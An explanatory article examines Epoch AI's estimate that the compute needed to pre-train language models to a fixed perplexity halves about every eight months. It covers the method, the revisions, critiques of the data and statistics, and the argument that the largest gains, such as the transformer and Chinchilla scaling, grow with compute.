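# Critiques of Epoch AI's eight-month estimate of algorithmic progress, and the case that gains depend on scale

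## How Epoch arrived at a halving every eight months

Algorithmic progress in language modelling means improvement in training methods, as distinct from growth in the computing power used for training. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute, so researchers usually express progress as a saving in compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and others worked at MIT's FutureTech group.

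If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. By comparison, Moore's law, the usual yardstick for hardware, has a doubling time of two years. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason in steps. Writers on AI often quote the figure beside others that measure something else, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) criticises.

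### What the estimate measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts a test text. To calculate the loss, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 20, or a loss of about 3.0, is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

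Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on D tokens, C is roughly 6ND. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. An innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. The largest single innovation in the period was the transformer, the attention-based architecture that displaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM after 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at their estimated rate. Multiplying physical compute by the gains from all such improvements gives effective compute. If physical compute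 is held fixed, effective compute doubles in the time it takes the compute requirement to halve.

Ho and colleagues gathered test scores for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. The scores came from three long-standing benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both built from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older corpus of newspaper English. About 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the analysis required. Some 103 of them were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks. The team took at most three models from each paper so that a few papers with many models would not dominate.

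Perplexity on old benchmarks allows comparison across a decade of models, though it looks dated beside modern tests of coding or mathematics. Researchers reported it on the same texts throughout that period, so a recurrent network from 2014 and a large transformer from 2022 can be compared on one scale.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

Models improved over these years partly because they grew. To separate growth from better methods, one needs a formula for what growth alone would have achieved, and scaling laws supply it. Ho and colleagues began with the law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

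L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each error shrinks as N or D grows.

The law has no place for the date, so the team added one. They supposed that a parameter in a later model does the work of several in an earlier one, and likewise for a token of training data:

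N_eff = N × exp[α′(Y − Y₀)] and D_eff = D × exp[β′(Y − Y₀)]

where Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. Put into the scaling law, this makes each error term shrink by a constant percentage every year even if N and D stay the same. Those two yearly rates are the whole of "algorithmic progress" in the model. They also absorb improvements in the quality of training data, which the method cannot tell apart from improvements in algorithms.

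This strong assumption makes progress exponential and gives every developer the same efficiency on the same date. Anson Ho, one of the paper's joint lead authors, later called the second simplification "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The assumption came from earlier work on image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. In it, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) chose a constant rate because their data were too thin to estimate each year's rate separately, and they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had really been constant.

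The equation can take many forms. For example, its constants can differ between benchmarks, progress can be confined to data, or transformers can have their own exponents. Ho and colleagues tried 15 such structures, each at six strengths of regularization (a penalty that discourages large coefficients), for a total of 90 candidates. They compared the candidates by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the equation to the others, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

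Epoch's preferred version of the equation lets A and B vary by benchmark, drops E because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably, and keeps a single pair of progress rates. Its mean squared error was 0.0486. Another version had a slightly lower error, 0.0485, but it used two more parameters and gave a separate rate for each benchmark. The best version with no progress over time had an error of 0.063, so a model's date helps predict its loss even after accounting for size and data. This is the first step in the argument for algorithmic progress. The preferred equation explains about 91% of the variation in held-out losses.

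The halving time then follows in a few steps. Call the yearly shrinkage of the parameter term α_year and its scaling exponent α_param, and use β_year and β_data for the data term. A year of progress shrinks the data term by a factor of exp(−β_year). To get the same reduction from more data alone, a developer would have to multiply D by exp(β_year/β_data). Effective data therefore grows at the rate β_year/β_data, and effective parameters at α_year/α_param. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add:

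halving time = ln 2 / (α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data)

The preprint's fitted values are α_year = 0.004, α_param = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β_data = 0.040. The sum 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 is about 0.96 a year, so the halving time is ln 2 / 0.96, or 0.72 years (roughly 8.7 months). The reported 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 bootstrap fits, each on a random resample of the dataset.

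The estimated rate is so fast because the exponent on data is small. The data term shrinks by only about 3.5% a year, but a developer would need about 2.5 times as much data to achieve that reduction by scale alone. A modest yearly improvement in loss therefore becomes a large yearly saving in compute, and a small error in either coefficient changes the estimate considerably. Nearly all of the estimated progress is in the data term, but this attribution is uncertain because the fit determines the sum of the two rates far better than the split between them.

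### Two versions of the result

The estimate differs between the paper's two main versions. The March 2024 preprint gives the 8.4 months just derived. Later that year, Ho and colleagues published a revision at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which the same preferred equation gives 6.1 months. For the revision, they rechecked the dataset, corrected errors and changed how they combine results across specifications. The preprint pooled the ten best candidates, which could include the same structure several times. The revision includes each structure only once, at its best regularization strength.

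| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| 90% interval | not reported | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Across specifications, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| 90% interval | not reported | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer | 7.2 | 9.6 |

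Data cleaning shifted the estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months, which is a large change for that kind of revision but, as the team pointed out, well inside the original interval. In the published abstract, Ho and colleagues kept "approximately every 8 months" and gave a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. That headline figure now rests on the 7.5-month median across specifications instead of the preferred model. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the preprint's narrower range of 5 to 14 months, so the eight-month figure appears with two quite different margins of error.

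The preprint's interval for its preferred model is a yearly compute saving of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The published interval across specifications is about 1.4-fold to more than 100-fold a year, and the team said it was sceptical of the fast end.

### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the rate over the nine years from 2014, the date of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute, to 2023. They concluded that better algorithms had improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew some 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Training compute has kept growing at a similar pace since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth for frontier language models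 at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months.

The 22,000 figure is very sensitive to the halving time. Nine years contain 14.4 halvings at 7.5 months each, and 2^14.4 is about 21,600, which matches the published total. At the preprint's 8.4 months, the total is about 7,400, and at the revised preferred model's 6.1 months, it is about 214,000. All three halving times are central estimates from one research project, yet the totals differ by a factor of nearly 30, even without the intervals around those estimates. The implied halving time also depends on the period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates the total as a gain from 2012 to 2023, which over eleven years would imply a halving about every nine months.

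Ho and colleagues wrote that no comparison in their dataset shows the 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. They thought this unsurprising, since such a comparison requires enormous old-style models that early researchers are unlikely to have trained. But they called the extrapolation naive and cautioned that some innovations may yield little at small scale.

The paper that gave forecasters their fast rate of algorithmic progress also separately estimated how much each factor contributed to lower perplexity. It used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of introducing the factors. On this measure, scaling up models and datasets accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%, so scale mattered more.

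### The evidence in its favour

The best argument for the estimate is that it changes little under many variations in method. In the preprint, adding back the irreducible loss E gives 8.8 months, allowing for differences in vocabulary size between models gives 8.0, modelling the correlation between results from the same paper gives 8.1, and requiring an optimal split between parameters and data gives 8.6. On the corrected dataset, the same four checks give 5.4, 5.5, 4.5 and 6.1 months. All four figures fell when the data changed, which suggests that the estimate depends more on the dataset than on these details of the equation. The definition of training data also matters more than these details. Counting tokens as often as the model saw them, instead of counting the dataset once, produced preprint medians from 3.5 to 9.2 months, depending on the treatment of repeated and missing data. All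 of these variants assume steady exponential progress shared by all developers, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

A second way to estimate the halving time, without the equation, is to pick a well-known model, find later models with about the same perplexity, and see how much less compute they used. The preprint did this for three models and found halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. These results are decent support for a halving time near eight months. The published version gives weaker support. Its two comparisons give 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for a model called ALiBi, both above the 90% interval of the revised preferred model, though inside the wider interval across specifications. Ho and colleagues did not rely on these comparisons, because few later models qualify and the rate depends on which reference model one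 picks.

Research on computer vision provides a check on the language-model estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a similar equation to 124 image classifiers and found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is close to the result for language models, but the check is not fully independent, because the method is nearly the same and both researchers also worked on the language study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had used a different approach in 2020. They retrained 15 published image models and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold, which corresponds to a halving every 16 months.

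Erdil and Besiroglu attributed part of the gap to that choice of target. AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, and a low target makes algorithmic progress look slower because an old method can reach it with a little extra compute. In their fitted model, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to less than one month at 88%.

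## Whether the data and statistics can support a precise rate

Most of the perplexity scores behind the eight-month estimate come from other teams, who tested under different conditions and built their models for their own reasons. Critics object to the scores, the sample and the statistics. Some of the errors they describe would make progress look faster than it was, and others would make it look slower.

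Ho and colleagues calculate that, at their estimated rate, one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. That is a small effect to detect in noisy data. Anything else that lowered later models' perplexity by 10% would look like an extra year of algorithmic progress.

### Perplexity as a measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes the model useful. The eight-month estimate also covers only pre-training, so as a measure of all progress in AI software it leaves out much of the recent gain. Newer estimates that use capability benchmarks overstate progress because developers can tune their models to the tests, though Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, guessed that this effect was modest.

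Changes in tokenization may also distort the estimate. A model that splits words into pieces makes more predictions per sentence, and each one is easier, so its perplexity per token can fall even if the model is no better. Ho and colleagues cite a recurrent network whose perplexity fell by about 30% after a switch to sub-word tokens, which is equivalent to more than three years of progress. They expected the wider switch to sub-word tokens to appear as a single jump around the first GPT models, which would exaggerate the estimated rate.

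A check for vocabulary size changed the preprint's estimated halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. Most models tested on a given benchmark had vocabularies of similar size, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank and 268,000 for WikiText-103, and the main equation already has separate constants for each benchmark. Tokenizer differences could therefore do little to distort the estimate, but the check also had little variation in vocabulary size to test.

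Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, probably matters more. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and contexts grew over the period. Ho and colleagues did not control for this. Their rough calculation puts the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts at 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Subtracting that share from the measured gain would lengthen an eight-month halving time to between about nine and 20 months. Whether to subtract it depends partly on how one defines algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues count longer contexts as a form of it, since new methods made them practical.

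Evaluation procedures also varied. Undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 improved one model's perplexity by about 10%. If such tricks became more common over time, they made progress look faster than it was. But evaluators of large models often saved money by moving through the test text in bigger steps, which gives the model less context for many tokens and can raise perplexity by about 10%. That would make later models look worse and progress look slower.

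Ho and colleagues reply that evaluation habits are unlikely to have changed enough from year to year to explain a steady 10% improvement. Some arithmetic supports them. Over eleven years, 10% a year compounds to a fall of about 69%. Suppose that every late model had gained 30% from sub-word tokens and another 10% from cleaner formatting, and that no early model had gained from either. Together these would explain about 40% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Even in this extreme case the trend would remain, but the halving time would rise from eight months to 13.

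### Wikipedia in the training data

Two of the three benchmarks consist of Wikipedia articles, and the web-scale datasets used to train later models often include Wikipedia. A model may have been trained on the test articles themselves, in which case it can partly reproduce them. Even if it was not, training on other Wikipedia articles helps it predict the style and subject matter of an encyclopedia. In either case, later models score better for a reason unrelated to their algorithms, which makes the estimated halving time too short.

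Changing the training data can greatly lower a single model's perplexity. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3, in which researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text while keeping the amount of training fixed. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop of 32%, which equals nearly four years of progress at the estimated rate.

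There is also a bias in the other direction. Early researchers often trained only on the benchmark's own training set, which resembles the test text more closely than anything else available. Later developers mostly pretrained on general web text, and a model not trained on the benchmark's training set is at a disadvantage. Ho and colleagues cite GPT-2, whose WikiText score suffered because it came after the move to large-scale pretraining but before Wikipedia was commonly included in the training data.

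For the published version, Epoch AI sorted the models in its sample by whether they had trained on the benchmark's training and test sets. About 85% had trained on only the training set, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on both. Refitting the equation to the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months, compared with 6.1 months for the whole sample. If leaked test text had been driving the result, removing the contaminated models should have lengthened the halving time, but it became slightly shorter. Any opposite bias from models that had not trained on the benchmark's training set also looks minor, because there were so few of them.

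The refit leaves some uncertainty because the 85% can include models that never saw the test articles but learned from millions of other Wikipedia articles. Nobody has measured how much this changes the halving time.

### Few old models, and two trends that rise together

The sample contains few models from before 2017, so the early years of the trend depend on a handful of papers. Ideally one would also compare models of the same size from different years, but training compute grew as algorithms improved, so most later models are both larger and better designed. A regression therefore has little evidence for how much of the gain came from each, and many different splits fit the data almost equally well.

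The coefficients show the problem. In the preprint, the yearly shrinkage of the parameter term has a 95% interval of −0.058 to 0.032, and that of the data term −0.002 to 0.080. Neither differs significantly from zero. Ho and colleagues explain that the combined rate is still significant because the two errors offset each other: resamples of the data that give a high value for one coefficient give a low value for the other. The margin is thin, though. Across 1,000 resamples, the simple sum of the two coefficients was positive in about 95%. (The halving time depends on a weighted version of this sum.)

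A stricter test is to drop the transformers and check whether the remaining models show steady progress. If they did, the trend could not be a by-product of one invention. The preprint's central estimate of the halving time for this subset is 8.8 months, but the 95% interval is −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. On the corrected data, the 90% interval is −11.7 to 8.0 months. About 127 models are too few for this test, so it neither supports nor refutes steady progress before and outside the transformer.

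Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by estimating separate rates before and after various years. The rates differed sharply when they split the data at the start of 2017, but only slightly at other dates. They did not conclude that progress had accelerated, and they said their method lacked the statistical power to settle the question.

The corrected data also made the result more sensitive to the definition of training data. In the published version, Ho and colleagues report medians from 1.7 to 6.1 months, depending on how they count repeated passes over the same text. One variant counts every repetition in full and assumes a single pass where the number is unknown. Its 95% interval is −7.3 to 20.2 months, so it shows no statistically significant progress. They reasonably distrust this variant, because some models in the sample made hundreds of passes over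 a small dataset, and a model learns far less from the hundredth pass than from the first.

### Labs choose how much to train

A larger sample would narrow these intervals but would not fix the problem that Parker Whitfill identified in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Some labs have better algorithms than others on the same date, which the equation does not account for. Labs also decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms perform in small experiments, so the size of a training run is related to the quality of its algorithms, which the dataset does not measure.

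To isolate the effect, Whitfill ignored the parameter term and the irreducible loss, which leaves

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is how far a lab's algorithms are ahead of the average for their date. Suppose that labs with better algorithms also use larger datasets. Loss then falls faster with D than the extra data alone would explain. Someone who fits the equation without ε will overestimate β, and the rate of progress, β_year/β, will come out too low. If labs with better algorithms use smaller datasets, the rate will come out too high.

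Whitfill proves that the bias in β_year/β has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. The theorem assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data helps, and that algorithms improved. It also assumes that the covariance is not too negative, meaning that it exceeds the negative of the variance left in ln D after removing its time trend.

Nobody knows whether the covariance is positive or negative. Labs with strong data engineering may well have strong algorithms too, which would mean that Ho and colleagues underestimated progress. But a lab with much better algorithms can beat its rivals without a huge dataset, and may see no reason to pay for one. In that case, Ho and colleagues overestimated progress.

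Whitfill then simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year (a halving time of about 18 months) and varied the correlation between ln D and ε, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The estimated rate was 16.5% (50 months) at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% (9 months) at −0.5. A moderate negative correlation could therefore produce an estimate close to eight months even if progress were half as fast. Whitfill warns that the sizes of these errors depend on how much he let labs differ, and that readers should not take them too seriously.

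Whitfill's most quoted number, a possible ninefold overstatement, comes from a separate comparison between two estimates of the exponent on data. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed, and so have no selection bias, give an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times smaller and lengthens the eight-month estimate to roughly six years. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

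The ninefold figure does not survive a check against his own formulas. It corrects β but leaves β_year alone, and selection distorts both. Combining his expressions for the two biases gives

true β_year = fitted β_year − (true β − fitted β) × g

where g is the yearly growth in ln D. With the preprint's fitted β_year of 0.036 and a true β of 0.37, the right-hand side is 0.036 − 0.33g, which is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 11% a year. The results of Whitfill's simulation imply that g in the real sample was about 0.95, or growth of roughly 2.6-fold a year. Selection could then explain the whole gap between the exponents only if algorithms had been getting much worse every year, which nobody believes.

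However, the formula's result is too sensitive to the exponent to support a precise rate. If the true exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.04, the halving time in this simplified model would rise from about 9 months to 16. At 0.08, there would be no progress. Even selection far too weak to explain the full gap could therefore make the estimate badly wrong.

Most of the gap must have another cause. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in that range the Chinchilla law has a slope similar to that of an earlier scaling law with a much smaller exponent. A second explanation is that the exponents describe different quantities. The experimental 0.37 applies to the part of the loss above an irreducible floor, while the preferred equation has no floor, so its 0.04 applies to the whole loss.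 Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because their exponents barely changed when they added a floor. But the floor they estimated was close to zero, so adding it could hardly have changed the exponents.

Anson Ho accepted the criticism in a 2026 article for Epoch AI. He repeated the ninefold figure as a possibility and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also disclosed that Whitfill had found a bug in the code behind the original estimate, though fixing it changed the numbers little. He estimated a threefold saving in compute per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold calculated from the updated data. The interval corresponds to a halving time between 2 and 20 months and does not include the uncertainty from selection.

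Ho still thinks that software improves efficiency several-fold a year, partly because different methods support that estimate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on models that labs chose to train and publish, and so Whitfill's objection applies to them too. To address this, Whitfill proposes experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changed how much compute labs had without changing their algorithms.

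### Better data or better algorithms

Ho and colleagues' rate includes gains from cleaner training text as well as from better architectures, so it overstates how fast researchers invent better algorithms. This doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to know how well models will perform with a given amount of compute.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the supposed algorithmic gain comes from data. His best example is Qwen3, an open model from 2025. Its architecture and training setup are almost identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. He attributed this to a larger training set that matches the tested tasks much more closely. He also pointed to spending on data, noting that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge offered this as a judgement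 from experience, without detailed evidence. To settle the matter, he proposed training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data with the same compute.

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They chose a representative open training recipe and a public dataset for each stage between 2019 and 2025, beginning with GPT-2 and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, the newer data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Changing both together improved compute efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which halves the compute needed for a given score about every 18 months.

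They concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute figures fit this conclusion less well. Independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold should multiply to about 44-fold, but a gain of 1.57-fold a year for six years is only about 15-fold. The two gains are probably harder to separate than the headline ratio suggests, though data contributed much more than recipes on these tests.

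It is less clear how this applies to an estimate that uses perplexity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats better data as a source of gains on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not in perplexity. In the discussion below the article, its author adds that better training data helps only slightly with perplexity on a fixed text. If so, most of Millidge's argument does not apply to the eight-month figure. The GPT-3 reimplementation is a counterexample, since changing its training data cut its perplexity by a third, but the new data included text very similar to the test text.

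The dataset from that experiment, the Pile, also appears in Patel and Han's study, where it did much worse than the older Reddit-linked collection. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different baselines. But they show that a dataset's value depends heavily on the test, so Patel and Han's ratio of data to recipes may not hold for WikiText.

Anson Ho partly agrees with Millidge. In his 2026 article for Epoch AI, he wrote that most of the improvement comes from better data, and he found the argument from synthetic data and distillation the most persuasive. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But Ho was not convinced that synthetic data and distillation explain enough of the progress, because some studies that try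 to exclude such models still find very fast progress. One of these is his own study with colleagues, which removed distilled models from its sample, so distillation cannot explain much of its eight-month figure. The study's equation assigns nearly all progress to the data term, but Ho considers this weak evidence for Millidge's view, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

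Patel and Han's combined rate is well below the threefold yearly saving that Ho reports, but they do not take this as a refutation. Their benchmarks differ from his, they kept the tokenizer and context length fixed, and they did not study synthetic data or text written by experts. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model can learn from mediocre text as well. Many improvements to training recipes may instead help large models most, with little effect at 10^19 FLOP and a much larger one in the biggest training runs.

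## The case that the largest gains grow with compute

The eight-month estimate doesn't account for improvements that help large models most. In the main equation that Ho and colleagues used, progress depends only on the publication date, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a small model must also halve it for the largest model. Such an innovation is scale-independent because its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every level of training compute. When an innovation is scale-dependent, its gain changes with compute, usually growing as compute increases.

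Ho and colleagues themselves warned that some older innovations, such as particular tokenizers, might stop helping as models grew. They also cited earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

### Epoch's tests of changing exponents

A method that benefits more from scale has larger scaling exponents, so its loss falls faster as the model and dataset grow. Ho and colleagues therefore tried equations in which the exponents could vary, and compared these equations' errors on held-out models with the error of the preferred equation.

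| Yearly progress | Scaling exponents | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fixed (preferred equation) | 0.0486 |
| Yes | Drift with the date | 0.0486 |
| Yes | Separate for transformers | 0.0500 |
| No | Drift with the date | 0.0630 |
| No | Separate for transformers | 0.0641 |
| No | Fixed | 0.0631 |

Letting the exponents change over time did not improve the fit when the equation already included yearly progress, and could not replace yearly progress when the equation left it out. Ho and colleagues concluded that this form of progress was negligible.

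The test of whether the exponents changed over time was weak. As printed, the equation ties them to the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by less than 0.1% between 2012 and 2023. Only a very large coefficient could have changed the exponents noticeably, and the fitted coefficients were around 0.001 to 0.01.

Giving transformers their own exponents is a better test. Even then, the publication date helps predict the loss, perhaps because it also tracks better data and longer contexts. This counts against the idea that the transformer's scaling explains the whole trend. But the sample has too few large recurrent networks to measure exponents well. An experiment can instead train both architectures on the same text over the same range.

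### How a gain can grow

Suppose that the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible floor) is aC^−α for the old method and bC^−α′ for the new one. Here α and α′ are the two methods' exponents on training compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with some smaller amount C′, where

aC^−α = bC′^−α′

Solving for C′ and dividing gives the compute-equivalent gain:

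C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with C for as long as both formulas hold.

On a graph of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, each method is a straight line that slopes down. The horizontal distance between two lines is the gain. The lines are parallel when the gain doesn't depend on scale, but a method with a larger exponent has a steeper line, so its gain grows as the target loss gets lower.

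The gain grows faster if one starts from the new method's budget and calculates how much compute the old method would need to get the same result. The gain is then (a/b)^(1/α) × C′^(α′/α − 1). The two versions differ greatly when the lines extend far beyond the data.

### Small experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20 to 50 from published translation results. They classed layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and rotary position encoding, which represents word order, as compute-independent. They estimated a gain of about 1.7 for each.

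They then trained small GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent changes to the attention mechanism made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means no change. In the larger model the gains were 0.93 and 0.96. This fits their theory, though neither change improved efficiency at either size. The supposedly compute-independent changes fit it less well. Their combined gain fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, when by definition it should have stayed about the same. Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend.

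Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech ran more detailed experiments. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Normalizing signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for the AdamW optimizer over the older SGD, 1.44 for rotary encoding and 1.17 for a newer activation function. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

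Multiplying the gains measured in separate ablations overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with four components reverted together. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. For the step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting, so an ablation exaggerates the newer component's value.

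The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the product of the separate gains. In the smaller model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, the gains nearly multiplied, with a measured combination of 3.48 against the 3.65 implied by the separate results. Either way, the gains are small. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 10-fold from the innovations they tested and less than another 10-fold in the literature, so at small scale these innovations could account for less than 100-fold of Epoch's 22,000-fold total.

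### The transformer's steeper line

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with compute by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models used the same web text and tokenizer. The team tuned the learning rate for each architecture, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a line to the best loss at each level of compute.

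| Architecture | Exponent on compute | Cut in reducible loss per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 6.0% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% |

Most of the change in slope comes with the transformer itself. The components added after 2017 barely alter it, and a separate run with SGD in place of AdamW also showed little difference in scaling. Still, taken at face value, the small gap between slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the modern transformer's advantage over the Retro one between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues treat that advantage as constant.

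With the exponents for the LSTM and the Retro transformer, the gain grows roughly as the cube root of the transformer's compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 10. Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines to the compute of leading models in 2017 and get a 77-fold gain.

This could explain why progress looked so steady. By their estimate, the training compute of leading models grows 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 60% a year, even if nobody invents a new algorithm. In a regression on publication dates, this growth would look like a steady series of new algorithms.

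### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

The other large scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 corrected this and recommended growing parameters and tokens at about the same rate.

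Gundlach and colleagues assume the Chinchilla law is true and calculate the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice. With 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. In their version of the Chinchilla formula, the best use of the same budget is a model of about 5 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens. The Kaplan-style model is trained on so little text that a model with the optimal balance of parameters and tokens can match its loss with less than a third of the compute.

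The exponents on parameters and data are the same in both cases. The gain grows because the Kaplan rule moves further from the best split as budgets increase, but it doesn't grow at every scale. Their formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP and almost no gain around 5 × 10^18, where the two rules agree. The gain then rises to 3.4 at 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23.

Ho and colleagues had made a similar calculation and found a smaller gain, from 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 times for models the size of Google's PaLM. They compared the best loss under each team's own scaling law, whereas Gundlach and colleagues apply both splits to the Chinchilla law.

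### Adding up the gains

In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain by 2023 from three factors:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (other innovations) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors are scale-dependent and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The third combines the post-2017 components with an estimate for mixture-of-experts models. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's 22,000-fold figure. Earlier versions gave a total of 6,930-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues also give in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The revision halved the total, which shows that the experiments determine it only loosely.

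The shortfall is less serious than it looks. Over nine years, a 3,360-fold gain halves compute requirements about every nine months, compared with every seven and a half months for a 22,000-fold gain.

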